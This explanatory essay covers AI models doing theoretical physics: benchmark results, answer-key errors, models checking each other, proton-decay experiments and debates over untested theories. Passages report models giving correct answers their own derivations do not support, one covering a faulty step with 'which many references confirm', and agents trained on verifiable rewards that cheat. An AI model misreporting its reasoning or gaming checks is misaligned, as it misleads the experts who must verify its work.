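Astra's correct answers cost about $2.37 each. Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved. The task was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution depended on a loose reading of the question.

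Astra's initial score was lower, at nearly 90 per cent, according to Understanding AI. The researchers then gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and its response was that the errors were in those solutions. The experts re-examined their work and agreed. Chandra and colleagues say only that this happened with "several" problems, but the rise from nearly 90 to 98 per cent suggests four or five. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day. He says it produces comments on nearly every one.

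These experts were working on problems in their own specialities, and still made mistakes in perhaps one solution in ten. Astra made fewer. But the researchers found the human errors by looking at disagreements, so they could have missed any problem where Astra and the expert made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems. Each agent tried each problem only once in each setting, so differences of a few problems mean little. GLM 5.3's better score without web search probably doesn't mean that searching is harmful.

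The program graded only the final numbers. This is a fair test of whether an agent can calculate, but a physicist working on a new problem has no answer key and has to rely on the derivation.

### When the answer key is wrong

As models improve, a failed test is more likely to be caused by a mistake in the answer key. Suppose a key has mistakes in 5 of 100 problems. If a model gets half of the problems wrong, its answers will differ from the key more than 50 times, and the key alone will be wrong in only two or three of those cases. If a model gets 2 problems wrong, its answers will differ from the key about seven times, and the key will be wrong in about five of those cases.

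*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found an extreme case of this. Physicists audited 152 apparent failures by leading models on three sets of problems drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 to errors in the problems, the reference answers or the grading, and only four to the models. On two of the three sets, most of the errors came from grading programs with fixed rules. After the auditors removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points, to between about 85 and 95 per cent.

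GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on a harder set of expert-written questions rose from 47 to 79 per cent after correction, which still leaves many real errors. The corrected scores may also be slightly too high, because an audit of failures misses wrong answers that happen to match the answer key, and the questions that auditors remove as flawed may include some of the hardest.

Even comparing an answer with a correct key can be difficult. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, each with a known formula as its answer. SymPy, a program for algebra, accepted 68 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers. Claude Opus 5, which had the reference solutions, checked the rest and accepted all of them. Many physics formulas depend on conventions, such as which direction counts as positive, so two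 correct answers can differ in ways that algebra alone can't reconcile. The researchers therefore included a language model in the verifier, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a program was supposed to remove.

### Correct answers without correct derivations

Twelve of the 39 models scored over 95 per cent in the study by Liu and colleagues. The weaker ones often got the physics wrong, while the stronger ones made smaller mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, got the square of a particle's mass wrong by a factor of two. Kimi K3 derived the right formula for a charge but then multiplied it by a constant to match the textbook convention, although the question specified a different convention. A few answers were marked wrong only because the model hadn't put them in a box as instructed.

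The derivations are a bigger concern for anyone who has to check AI-written papers. Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, 7.2 per cent of correct answers were not supported by the model's own reasoning. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find how a theory's central charge depends on a quantity λ. Its last written step implied that the charge was 2 regardless of λ, but it then gave the correct formula, with the comment "which many references confirm". The model had probably seen the formula in training. On a new problem, it would have had no formula to remember, and the same faulty derivation would have led to a wrong answer.

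The rate was between about 20 and 40 per cent for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 was the judge again, so the figures depend on how accurately it read the derivations. But the trend suggests that some of the trouble Schwartz had with Claude Opus 4.5 is specific to older models. However, these problems had known answers, and most were much shorter than his two-week project. A model has more opportunity to cover up a mistake in a 20-page paper.

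### Asking another model

If experts are too busy to read a derivation, another model can read it in minutes. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations in detail, and the models caught some of one another's errors. GPT also solved an integral that Claude had failed to do. Schwartz treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms. For example, none of them could correctly handle a stray log(4π) that arises from a standard convention for removing infinities.

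TheoPhysEval gives further evidence of shared errors. In the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM both used formulas from the original paper that are valid only in five dimensions. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. Different companies built these models, but all were trained on much the same papers and textbooks, so they can all misapply the same familiar formula.

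Checking a result with a second model is much less useful when both models make the same errors. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 calculations, and a second model overlooks one mistake in ten. If the oversights are random, one wrong result gets through on average. But if four of the ten mistakes come from a formula that also misleads the second model, all four get through, along with an average of 0.6 of the other six, for a total of 4.6 instead of one. A third model with the same weakness would catch most of the 0.6 but none of the four.

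A second model is therefore more useful when its answer differs. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and an expert can look for the step where the derivations diverge instead of checking every line equally closely. TheoPhysEval's contributors found their own errors in roughly this way. A model can also catch an expert's slip because the two tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

But false alarms use up experts' time. Without web access, Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible. With web access, Opus 5.5 disagreed with two of Astra's 49 correct answers and left a third problem blank, so a physicist using Opus to check those answers would have had to look into three that were already right. Karch's daily checks could also raise false alarms, since he doesn't say how many of Astra's comments identify real errors.

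Recomputing a result by a different method, as Claude did for the nine-loop amplitude, protects against shared errors better than another reading of the derivation does, but many derivations have no second method.

### More papers than readers

Physicists submitted about 30 per cent more papers on high-energy theory to their main public archive between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Understanding AI. The largest annual increase in the previous two decades was 8 per cent. The number of experts who can read these papers has not grown nearly as fast. Schwartz told the newsletter that many of the papers are badly written but that the science is "probably pretty solid". Nobody can be sure of this, because nobody has time to read all the papers.

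Schwartz's project shows why the gap could widen. Claude finished a first pass in hours and a first draft in three days, and most of the remaining time went on finding and correcting its mistakes. The gluon formula needed 12 hours of computing and then a week of human work, and Dixon took two weeks to check the nine-loop amplitude. All these people were leading specialists who badly wanted to know the answer. A referee for an ordinary paper has other demands on their time and may not care much about the result. By October, Schwartz was running 20 sessions at once, each with 10 to 20 agents, and they produced far more than he could check the way he had checked the C-parameter paper.

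Physicists are already adapting to the influx of papers. Aron Wall of Syracuse University, who also consults for Anthropic, says he usually reads a paper only if somebody tells him about it. This saves time but favours authors with well-connected friends, and a correct result by an unknown author could go unread for years. Zamponi told Physics World that the field urgently needs better ways to filter and review the influx. Screening every paper with a model would be affordable if each paper cost a few dollars, as each TheoPhysEval problem did. The model would probably catch many algebra slips, but a paper that passed could still contain the sort of error that models share.

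The supply of expert readers may also shrink. Schwartz knew which checks to run from years of experience with such calculations, and Karch says that students pick up the underlying concepts by grinding through problems. The problems in TheoPhysEval resemble those supervisors used to give new research students, and an agent can now solve them for a few dollars. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, who helped start the project, told Understanding AI that he isn't taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of what their futures might look like.

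## What can only a new experiment decide?

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed SU(5), a theory that unifies the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. An expert could have checked every line of their short paper without learning that the theory was false. The algebra is right and the anomalies cancel, but the simplest version of SU(5) predicts that protons decay too quickly to be consistent with experimental results.

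### A theory with nothing left over

Each generation of the Standard Model has 15 matter particles, counting quark colours and left- and right-handed versions separately. SU(5) sorts them into only two families, one of five and one of ten, using antiparticles in place of the right-handed particles. The family of five contains the electron, the neutrino and the anti-down quark in three colours. In SU(5), the electric charges in a family must add up to zero, so the three antiquarks must balance the electron's charge of −1. Each therefore has a charge of 1/3, which explains why quark charges come in thirds.

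The theory also contains new particles, called X bosons, that can turn one member of a family into another. Through an X boson, a proton's two up quarks can turn into a positron and an anti-down quark. The antiquark then joins the remaining down quark to form a neutral pion, so the proton has decayed into a positron and a pion.

The proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the X boson's mass. Physicists estimated this mass by calculating the energy at which the three forces would become equally strong, which came to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ GeV. A threefold error in the mass changes the predicted lifetime by a factor of 81, so the predictions were rough. Around 1980, a typical estimate was 10³⁰ years, give or take a factor of about 100.

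### Watching water

Physicists can test whether protons last 10³⁰ years on average, even though the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3.3 × 10³² protons, so about 330 would decay every year if that were their average lifetime.

In the early 1980s, the IMB collaboration filled a cavity in an Ohio salt mine with 8,000 tonnes of water and lined it with light sensors to detect the flash from a decaying proton. If the proton's lifetime were 10³⁰ years, about 240 protons would have decayed in the central 3,300 tonnes in 80 days. The physicists saw no decays in their first 80 days of data, and in 1983 they reported a lower limit on the lifetime of 6.5 × 10³¹ years. By 1990 they had raised the limit to 5.5 × 10³² years, which was longer than almost anyone had predicted from the simplest version of SU(5).

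Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-tonne detector under a Japanese mountain, has continued the search since 1996. Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e⁺π⁰*, gave its first limit on this decay. The collaboration raised the limit in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2009) and in two papers that open with the same title, one from 2016 and one from 2020:

| Year | Detector | Exposure (thousand tonne-years) | Lower limit (years) |
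|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | IMB | 0.7 | 6.5 × 10³¹ |
| 1998 | Super-Kamiokande | 25.5 | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 2009 | Super-Kamiokande | 140.9 | 8.2 × 10³³ |
| 2016 | Super-Kamiokande | 306 | 1.6 × 10³⁴ |
| 2020 | Super-Kamiokande | 450 | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the 2016 figure. An exposure of 306 thousand tonne-years is equivalent to observing about 10³⁵ protons for a year. The detector identifies about 40 per cent of these decays, partly because an oxygen nucleus often absorbs the pion before it escapes. If the expected number of observed decays were 2.3, there would be a 10 per cent chance of seeing none. Physicists saw none, so with 90 per cent confidence the lifetime is at least 10³⁵ × 0.4 / 2.3, or about 1.7 × 10³⁴ years. The published limit is slightly lower because it also allows for uncertainties in the measurement.

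To test a proton lifetime ten times longer, physicists need about ten times as much water or ten times as many years. Because the lifetime grows as the fourth power of the X boson's mass, the larger experiment would test X bosons only 1.8 times as heavy. Between 1998 and 2020, Super-Kamiokande raised its lifetime limit by a factor of 15, which roughly doubled the mass it could test.

These limits exclude the simplest SU(5) theory but not unification in general. The simplest version was easy to refute because the measured strengths of the forces fixed the mass of its X boson, so nobody could adjust the theory to make protons last longer. More elaborate theories have heavier X bosons or other ways for protons to decay, and physicists are still looking for proton decay. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026) describes a search for decays that produce two neutral pions.

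A theory with stable protons is just as mathematically consistent as one in which protons decay, so physicists could not have determined by calculation which kind of theory describes the world.

### Forty-eight years and ninety-nine years

IMB needed only 80 days of data to reach its first limit, but other predictions have taken much longer to test. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and didn't find it until 2012. The theory didn't specify the particle's mass, so they had to search one range after another. By 2000, experiments at CERN's previous collider, LEP, had ruled out masses below about 114 GeV. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) then found the particle, with a mass of 125 GeV. The LHC cost more than four billion Swiss francs, even though it reused LEP's tunnel.

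Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected one 99 years later. Part of the delay was theoretical, because Einstein came to doubt that the waves existed in 1936 and physicists argued until the late 1950s about whether they carried energy. The waves were also extremely hard to detect. The one that the two LIGO detectors in the United States registered in September 2015 changed the length of their four-kilometre arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or 1/400 of the width of a proton. By then the US government had spent about $1.1 billion on the project over four decades.

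Physicists had found good indirect evidence of gravitational waves much sooner and at far lower cost. In 1974, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor used an existing radio telescope to discover a pulsar orbiting another star. Over the following years, the orbit shrank at the rate expected if the pair was losing energy to gravitational waves.

### Fifteen powers of ten

The most direct experiment on quantum gravity is out of reach. Theories of quantum gravity should differ clearly from general relativity at around the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity between particles becomes as strong as the other forces. That is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times the 13,600 GeV at which the LHC collides protons. A ring with the LHC's magnets would have to be more than 2,500 light-years around to reach the Planck energy.

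But experiments can sometimes test very high energies indirectly. An X boson is about a hundred billion times too heavy for the LHC to produce, but it would still make an occasional proton decay in a tank of water. Great distances can also magnify a tiny effect. Some physicists suggested that quantum gravity might slow a photon by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a 31 GeV photon from an explosion more than seven billion light-years away. The suggested effect would have delayed it by more than a second, but it arrived less than a second after the explosion's first light. This excluded the simplest form of the idea, but not string theory or its main rivals, because none of them clearly predicts such a delay.

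### Experiments that run overnight

Many experiments fit in one room, and AI systems have begun to run some of them. Logan Wright of Yale University builds experiments in which a computer controls every setting and records every result, then gives an AI system control of the computer. In one, Anthropic's Claude fires laser pulses of different shapes at rubidium atoms and collects the data. According to The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Claude does a week's worth of human work in a night, and people can send it suggestions.

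Claude has also worked on the lasers that the company QuEra uses to hold and control atoms in its quantum computers. A disturbance can push a laser off its exact frequency, which stops the computer. QuEra says its engineers spent two to three weeks writing a recovery program, which could handle only the failures they had thought of. They then let Claude experiment on a test laser, including overnight, by repeatedly making a change and reading the instruments.

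The engineers turned the best methods into a control program that runs without a language model. According to *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the program restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials. Most recoveries took less than six seconds, while a specialist needs five to ten minutes. Claude also found and fixed a defect that people had missed when calibrating the laser by hand. QuEra and Anthropic are reporting on their own work, and the test covered only one part of a quantum computer.

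In this experiment, the laser itself served as the verifier, because a computer could detect within seconds whether it held its frequency. This is slower than running code but fast enough for an AI system to learn by trial and error.

Restoring a laser doesn't test a new theory of nature. Neither do most experiments on how rubidium responds to light, because quantum mechanics already describes the atom well. But small experiments can look for new physics. The Axion Dark Matter Experiment looks for axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter, by trying to turn them into microwaves in a strong magnetic field. Nobody knows the axion's mass, so the experimenters have to scan one frequency after another with very sensitive amplifiers. Sabah's *Yapay zeka, kuantum bilişim ve karanlık madde araştırmalarına hız kazandıracak* (2026) reports that tuning these amplifiers by hand takes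 hours, and that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are training an AI agent to do it, which would leave more time for the search.

Laboratory-sized experiments can test for some particles that are too heavy for the LHC. For example, a heavy particle could make the electron's charge slightly lopsided. In 2023, physicists in Colorado found no such effect in electrons held inside molecules. Their result restricts some theories with particles above 10,000 GeV. But it applies only to particles that would affect the electron in this way, and seeing an effect would not have identified the particle that caused it.

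Tabletop experiments might also show whether gravity is a quantum force. In 2017 two groups proposed placing two tiny objects near each other, each in a superposition of two positions, and checking whether gravity alone could entangle them (link their quantum states). Nobody has managed this yet. A positive result would be strong evidence that gravity follows quantum rules, but it wouldn't favour string theory over other quantum theories of gravity, since these theories are expected to give the same result.

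AI does less to reduce the cost of a large experiment. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* reports that AI is tuning the controls of Mu2e, an experiment near Chicago that looks for muons turning into electrons. Better tuning can get more data out of such a machine, but it doesn't remove the cost of building it.

### When a simulation is enough

A simulation can replace a measurement when physicists already trust the equations under the simulated conditions and can control the error from the computer's approximations. When Mario Krenn was a student in Vienna, nobody in his group could work out how to arrange their equipment to produce a certain quantum effect. According to stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor*, he described the available components mathematically, left a program searching through combinations overnight,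 and had a working design the next day. The program could test each design without building it because the physics of lenses, mirrors and lasers is well known. Researchers have since used similar searches to propose more sensitive gravitational-wave detectors.

If the equations are in doubt, a simulation can only show what would follow from them. A simulation of SU(5) would show protons decaying after about 10³⁰ years, however carefully the programmer wrote it. Physicists need such simulations to learn what a decay would look like before they can search for one. IMB's result came from comparing that expectation with what its detector recorded in a tank of water.

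Simulations that match existing measurements have the same limitation. In 2008, for example, physicists used QCD on a grid to calculate the masses of the proton and several related particles, and their results matched the measured values to within a few per cent. This agreement was excellent evidence for QCD only because experimenters had already measured those masses.

### Trusting a theory without a test

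String theory replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings and includes gravity along with the other forces. It has no experimental confirmation, but many physicists who work on it think it is probably on the right track. The philosopher Richard Dawid has argued that this confidence can be reasonable, partly because physicists have searched hard for an alternative and haven't found one.

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) put this reasoning in terms of probability. Finding no rival is more likely if few rivals exist, and a theory is more likely to be right if it has few rivals. They prove that, under five assumptions, failing to find a rival raises the probability that the theory agrees with all observations, past and future. The proof holds even if the number of rivals might be infinite, as long as the physicist isn't certain that it is.

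Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a theory has no rivals and an 80 per cent chance that it has nine. In the second case, all ten theories are equally likely to be right. The theory's chance of being right is therefore 20 per cent plus a tenth of 80 per cent, or 28 per cent. How much this changes after an unsuccessful search depends on how good the search was:

| Chance that the search would find an existing rival | Chance that the theory is right after finding none |
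|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 30% |
| Either of these, with equal probability | 40% |

In the last row, the physicist also has to raise the probability that the search was poor from 50 to 77 per cent. Dawid and colleagues recognise that failing to find a rival may be better evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is right.

The result also depends on what the physicist believed at the start. If she gave the theory a 0.1 per cent chance of having no rivals, even the better search would raise its chance of being right only from about 10 to 11 per cent. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument matters only for people who start with implausible probabilities. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that suitable starting probabilities are plausible in a field with a record of success. van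 Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, raises the more basic objection that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without observations of the things it describes.

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, agrees that the argument is weak by itself and combines it with two others. One is that similar theories in the same field have usually passed experimental tests. The other is that the theory unexpectedly explains things it wasn't designed to explain. He gives no such weight to beauty or elegance, because nobody can measure them and there is no independent reason to think they make a theory more likely to be right.

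### The objections

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, published in the journal Nature, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk (2014) accused Dawid of "moving the goalposts" by letting theoretical discoveries take the place of observations. They listed SU(5) among the beautiful theories that experiments had proved wrong. They also argued that physicists can't know that no alternative exists, and that gravity may not need to be unified with the other forces. In their view, a theory isn't scientific if no observation would persuade its supporters to give it up.

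They quoted with approval the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's remark that "post-empirical science is an oxymoron". Hossenfelder, who has worked on ways to test quantum gravity, later warned on her blog, Backreaction (2017), that pseudoscience can take hold more easily when there is a long delay between a hypothesis and its test. But she also wrote that new problems sometimes require new methods, and that insisting on the ideals of the past might leave physicists stuck.

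Dawid's main reply is that "confirmation" means something weaker to philosophers than to physicists. When he writes that an argument confirms a theory, he means that it makes the theory more probable, perhaps only slightly. He says that no theory has ever been conclusively confirmed without empirical evidence, and he expects strong experimental tests to remain the only way to do it. This answers the charge that he wants to exempt string theory from testing, but it doesn't fully answer Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory of quantum gravity. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) accepts that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments to choose which theories to develop. He objects that relying on them too heavily makes science less reliable, and that some string theorists welcomed Dawid's word "confirmation" as if it had its usual meaning.

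The record of past successes is also hard to assess. Dawid's best example is the Higgs boson. Long before its discovery in 2012, most particle physicists expected to find it, because they knew of no good alternative to the general mechanism behind it. SU(5) also impressed many physicists, but it failed. Dawid could reply that SU(5) always had rivals, so his argument never applied to it. But *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) raises a similar problem for string theory, calling Dawid's use of his criteria there "extremely generous and not really solid". Other approaches to quantum gravity exist, and physicists disagree about whether they are good enough to count as alternatives.

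### A search by AI

An AI system could look for rivals far more widely than people have. Finding none would mean much only if the system was likely to notice theories that people had missed. In the example above, the physicist with mixed expectations about the search ended up at 40 per cent. If an AI system had a 90 per cent chance of finding any rival that people had overlooked, and found nothing, the figure would rise to 85 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, because it had learned its approach to the problem from the same papers, the figure would rise only to 42 per cent.

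Physicists could estimate that chance by testing the system on old problems, as Hassabis proposed doing with general relativity, but they would learn little from a single success about how often the system misses a theory. Quantum gravity may also be harder than any problem in the test.

The search would also need a way to recognise a rival. A program can quickly reject candidates with anomalies, but a rival also has to reproduce general relativity at large distances and agree with every particle experiment. Early versions of a theory rarely come with the calculations to show this. String theory began as a theory of the strong force, and an AI system that saw only that early version could easily have rejected it as a theory of gravity. If the system rejected real rivals, physicists would see an empty list and become too confident. Finding even one good rival would be more informative, because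 experts could examine it and the no-alternatives argument would lose its premise.

A proof that no rival theory can exist would be far stronger than a failed search for one. Theorists have made some progress toward such proofs with methods like the bootstrap. 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* and the posts published with it report that Grant Remmen, at the 2026 amplitudes conference, described deriving scattering amplitudes like those of string theory from fewer and fewer assumptions. Physicists can still dispute the remaining assumptions, and only observations can show whether they hold in nature.

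### Disputes that a proof could settle

Von Hippel points out on 4gravitons that physicists need experiments to find out which theory of quantum gravity is correct, but that many of their current disputes are about mathematics:

| Approach | What its supporters believe | What critics doubt |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | A single theory lies behind all the known versions | Whether that theory exists |
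| Loop quantum gravity | Space made of tiny discrete units can look like ours at large scales | Whether the units form a smooth space or a crumpled mess |
| Asymptotic safety | The strength of gravity settles down at very high energies, which avoids the usual infinities | Whether the evidence from approximate calculations is good enough |

If physicists could give one of these theories exact axioms, a mathematician or an AI system might be able to prove one side right. Von Hippel thinks this has become more realistic because AI systems can train on mathematics written in Lean. The hard part would be agreeing on the axioms. Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory for decades, yet OpenAI still needed a committee of experts to examine whether its theorem was about that theory. A committee examining a theorem about string theory would have no complete definition to compare it with.

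A negative proof would settle more than a positive one. If someone proved that a version of loop quantum gravity can't produce a smooth space, physicists could abandon that version without an experiment. A proof that it can would remove an objection, but the theory could still be wrong about our universe.

Several theories might survive every such proof, and von Hippel doubts that greater technical skill would be enough to choose among them. He sees solving quantum gravity as a question of "which bullets you're willing to bite". One physicist may accept unseen extra dimensions in return for a theory that covers all the forces, while another may prefer a theory of gravity alone. Von Hippel suggests that an AI system might get people to accept one of these choices, but that this would take extraordinary persuasiveness, not scientific ability alone.

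## Should theoretical physics be grouped with mathematics?

Some questions in theoretical physics are mathematical, so a proof could settle them, and others are about nature. Quantum gravity includes both kinds. Anyone predicting where AI will make its first major discoveries has to decide which kind matters more. Some people group theoretical physics with mathematics, some group only part of it there, and others think the comparison is misleading.

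### Cheap, fast and digital

*How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, makes the case for grouping theoretical physics with mathematics. Three researchers and a science writer at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences wrote it with a researcher at Google DeepMind. They contrast both fields with laboratory science, where an AI system has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish, and write that experiments in mathematics and theoretical physics are "cheap, fast and digital".

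They use "experiments" to mean computations. A mathematician can list a million prime numbers and look for a pattern, and a string theorist can calculate the properties of thousands of possible shapes for the extra dimensions. Both get large amounts of exact data, but the string theorist's data don't show whether extra dimensions exist.

Most of the comment's evidence comes from mathematics, including OpenAI's disproof in May 2026 of Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. For physics, Burtsev and colleagues mention only that similar methods help to find hidden patterns and exact formulas. They also say that people still choose the questions and that no AI system has yet invented a radically new concept in either field. Their argument therefore supports grouping the fields by how easily a system can try out ideas, but it doesn't show that both will produce equally big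 discoveries.

The grouping is partly a matter of convention. Yang-Hui He's *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* follows the British academic practice of treating theoretical physics as a branch of mathematics. It also quotes the mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who called mathematics "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". Taken literally, Arnold's remark counts against the grouping, because it implies that experiments in the rest of physics are expensive.

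Mint also expects theoretical physics to be the next science AI disrupts, because it is closely related to mathematics. David Tong of the University of Cambridge told the paper that physicists now obviously turn to a language model for calculations, and that this hadn't been true three months earlier.

In *Some Notes on AI*, Woit reports David Kaplan's much bolder forecast that AI agents will replace the best theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study within two or three years. Woit calls this unlikely, but he doesn't give Kaplan's reasons or say what would count as replacing a theorist. The definition matters a lot because agents could learn to do these theorists' calculations years before they could decide what to calculate. Woit thinks agents will soon be better than people at the calculations that fill much of the field, so he and Kaplan may disagree more about what the best theorists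 do than about AI.

### Dividing the subject

Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, a group of particle theorists in the United States, take a middle position. Their *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (October 2026) responds to the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. They distinguish theory building from theory discovery. In theory building, physicists start from principles and calculate whether a model reproduces known results. In theory discovery, they start from a large set of measurements and work back to a theory that could have produced them.

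The paper singles out formal theory, the most mathematical part of the field, as a natural place to test AI systems that work on their own. Its data come from definitions, so researchers can produce and check them without an experiment. For example, a program could count how many of a given list of shapes for string theory's extra dimensions lead to three generations of particles. No such count could determine what dark matter is made of, since many consistent theories offer a candidate. The paper asks for computing resources and a national organisation, so its authors have a reason to present their field as promising. But the distinction they draw between formal theory and the rest of the field reflects a real difference in what it takes to check an answer.

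The difference doesn't always follow the boundaries between subfields. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) gives an example from materials science. Physicists can solve the basic equation for electrons exactly only for hydrogen, so for crystals they use approximations, most often density functional theory. With care, separately written programs agree on a crystal's energy to within a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. But the standard approximations underestimate the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. For silicon, a common version gives about 0.6 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.1. A new program could therefore match all the others and still be wrong about silicon, and a physicist would discover the error only by comparing the result with a measurement. That measurement already exists, so the external check takes only slightly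 more effort than the internal one.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt and colleagues, July 2026) sorts discoveries by what is new in them, which leads to different predictions. A complete definition of string theory would belong to formal theory, so by Fleming and colleagues' reasoning it should be a good target for AI. But it would probably need a new framework, and Shalyt and colleagues found no example of AI discovering one. If an AI system produced such a definition in the next few years, that would suggest that ease of checking is the better guide to where AI succeeds.

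### Knowing what to calculate

In November 2026, The New York Times ran the headline "A.I. Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?" The article's summary, as reproduced in Omni's *Först matematiken*, opens with the prediction that the need to test theories in the world will set a limit. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟ علماء يجيبون*, Suvrat Raju, who helped create TheoPhysEval, sees another limit in current models' lack of scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth asking.

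Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Understanding AI that in his part of physics "the vast majority of the work is figuring out what to do", and that by the time he has something to calculate he is about 95 per cent done. If a project takes 100 days and 95 of them go on working out what to do, an AI system that did the calculation instantly would save only five days. If the calculation took 80 of the 100 days, the same system would make the project five times as fast. Even a system that never made a mistake would therefore help some physicists much more than others. Harlow uses language models mainly to learn ideas from neighbouring fields.

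Some physicists already treat the research question as the valuable part of their work. Bigganchinta, a Bengali science magazine, describes Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, hurrying to finish a project before an AI system can. She won't discuss the details because somebody might type a few words into a chatbot and publish the solution first. Andreas Karch told Understanding AI that physicists with a big idea now have to be much more guarded.

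AI could also lead researchers to choose worse questions. An analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers, described in Mint, found that researchers who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI use reduced the range of topics by almost 5 per cent. In a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, almost half said that AI pushes them towards safer projects, and only 28 per cent thought it was helping them do more speculative work. Neither study was specifically about theoretical physics.

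Mathematicians have to choose good questions too, but they have also spent centuries writing down precise questions that they can't answer. Erdős alone left hundreds, and an AI company can work through them without having to come up with good questions itself. Physicists have fewer such lists. Many of their biggest questions, such as what happens inside a black hole, don't yet have a precise statement that an AI system could try to prove or disprove.

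### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

Training models against a proof checker could help them with physics, even where physics has no equivalent checker, if the skill they learn is general. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that nobody knows whether it is, and raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while remaining poor at tasks far from mathematics and coding.

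AI systems' test scores in mathematics and theoretical physics have risen together. First Proof gives AI systems unpublished research problems in mathematics, and experts grade the answers. *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the best systems solved a few in February 2026, six or seven out of ten in June and nine out of ten in October. In theoretical physics, Raju reported in September that the leading models could solve about 60 per cent of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them soon afterwards.

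This looks like skill carrying over from mathematics, but AI companies may simply be buying physics problems to train on as well. Understanding AI reports that physics students earn $80 to $100 an hour writing training problems for data companies. If each problem took eight hours to write and solve, 10,000 problems would cost at most $8 million. An answer key then serves as the verifier, though it may contain mistakes. A fair test would train one of two copies of a model further on mathematics alone, then compare both copies on unpublished physics problems. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models because they don't control the training.

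The supply of hard problems with known answers is also limited. Raju isn't planning a second version of his benchmark, because contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could, and he thinks the models have reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do. Beyond that limit, a model has to rely on habits it learned elsewhere, and some of these may be bad. Fleming and colleagues note that training on verifiable rewards has produced rapid progress, but also agents that cheat. A habit of passing checks by any means does less harm in mathematics, where Lean rejects false proofs, than in a physics derivation that only a busy expert can judge.

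Physicists' experience so far suggests that AI's technique carries over from mathematics to physics better than its judgement does. Sky News Arabia reports that a model helped Nathaniel Craig with a mathematical problem connected with the Standard Model and suggested another way to handle infinite quantities. In a separate trial, a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude to choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper on it together. The models produced a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check it.

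### What the prizes reward

Whether AI has made a major discovery in physics also depends on whether a theory can count as one before anybody has observed what it predicts. The two best-known prizes in the field differ on this. Alfred Nobel's will asks for the most important discovery or invention in physics and doesn't mention experimental confirmation, but in practice the Nobel committee usually waits for observations before it rewards a prediction. The Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics, which the investor Yuri Milner founded in 2012 and which is worth $3 million, often doesn't:

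| Theoretical work | Observational support | Prize and year of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism behind the Higgs boson (1964) | Physicists found the particle in 2012 | Nobel, 2013 |
| A third generation of quarks (1973) | Physicists found its two quarks in 1977 and 1995 | Nobel, 2008 |
| Proof that general relativity makes black holes hard to avoid (1965) | Stars orbit an invisible mass at the centre of our galaxy | Nobel, 2020 |
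| Radiation from black holes (1974) | None | Special Breakthrough Prize, 2012 |
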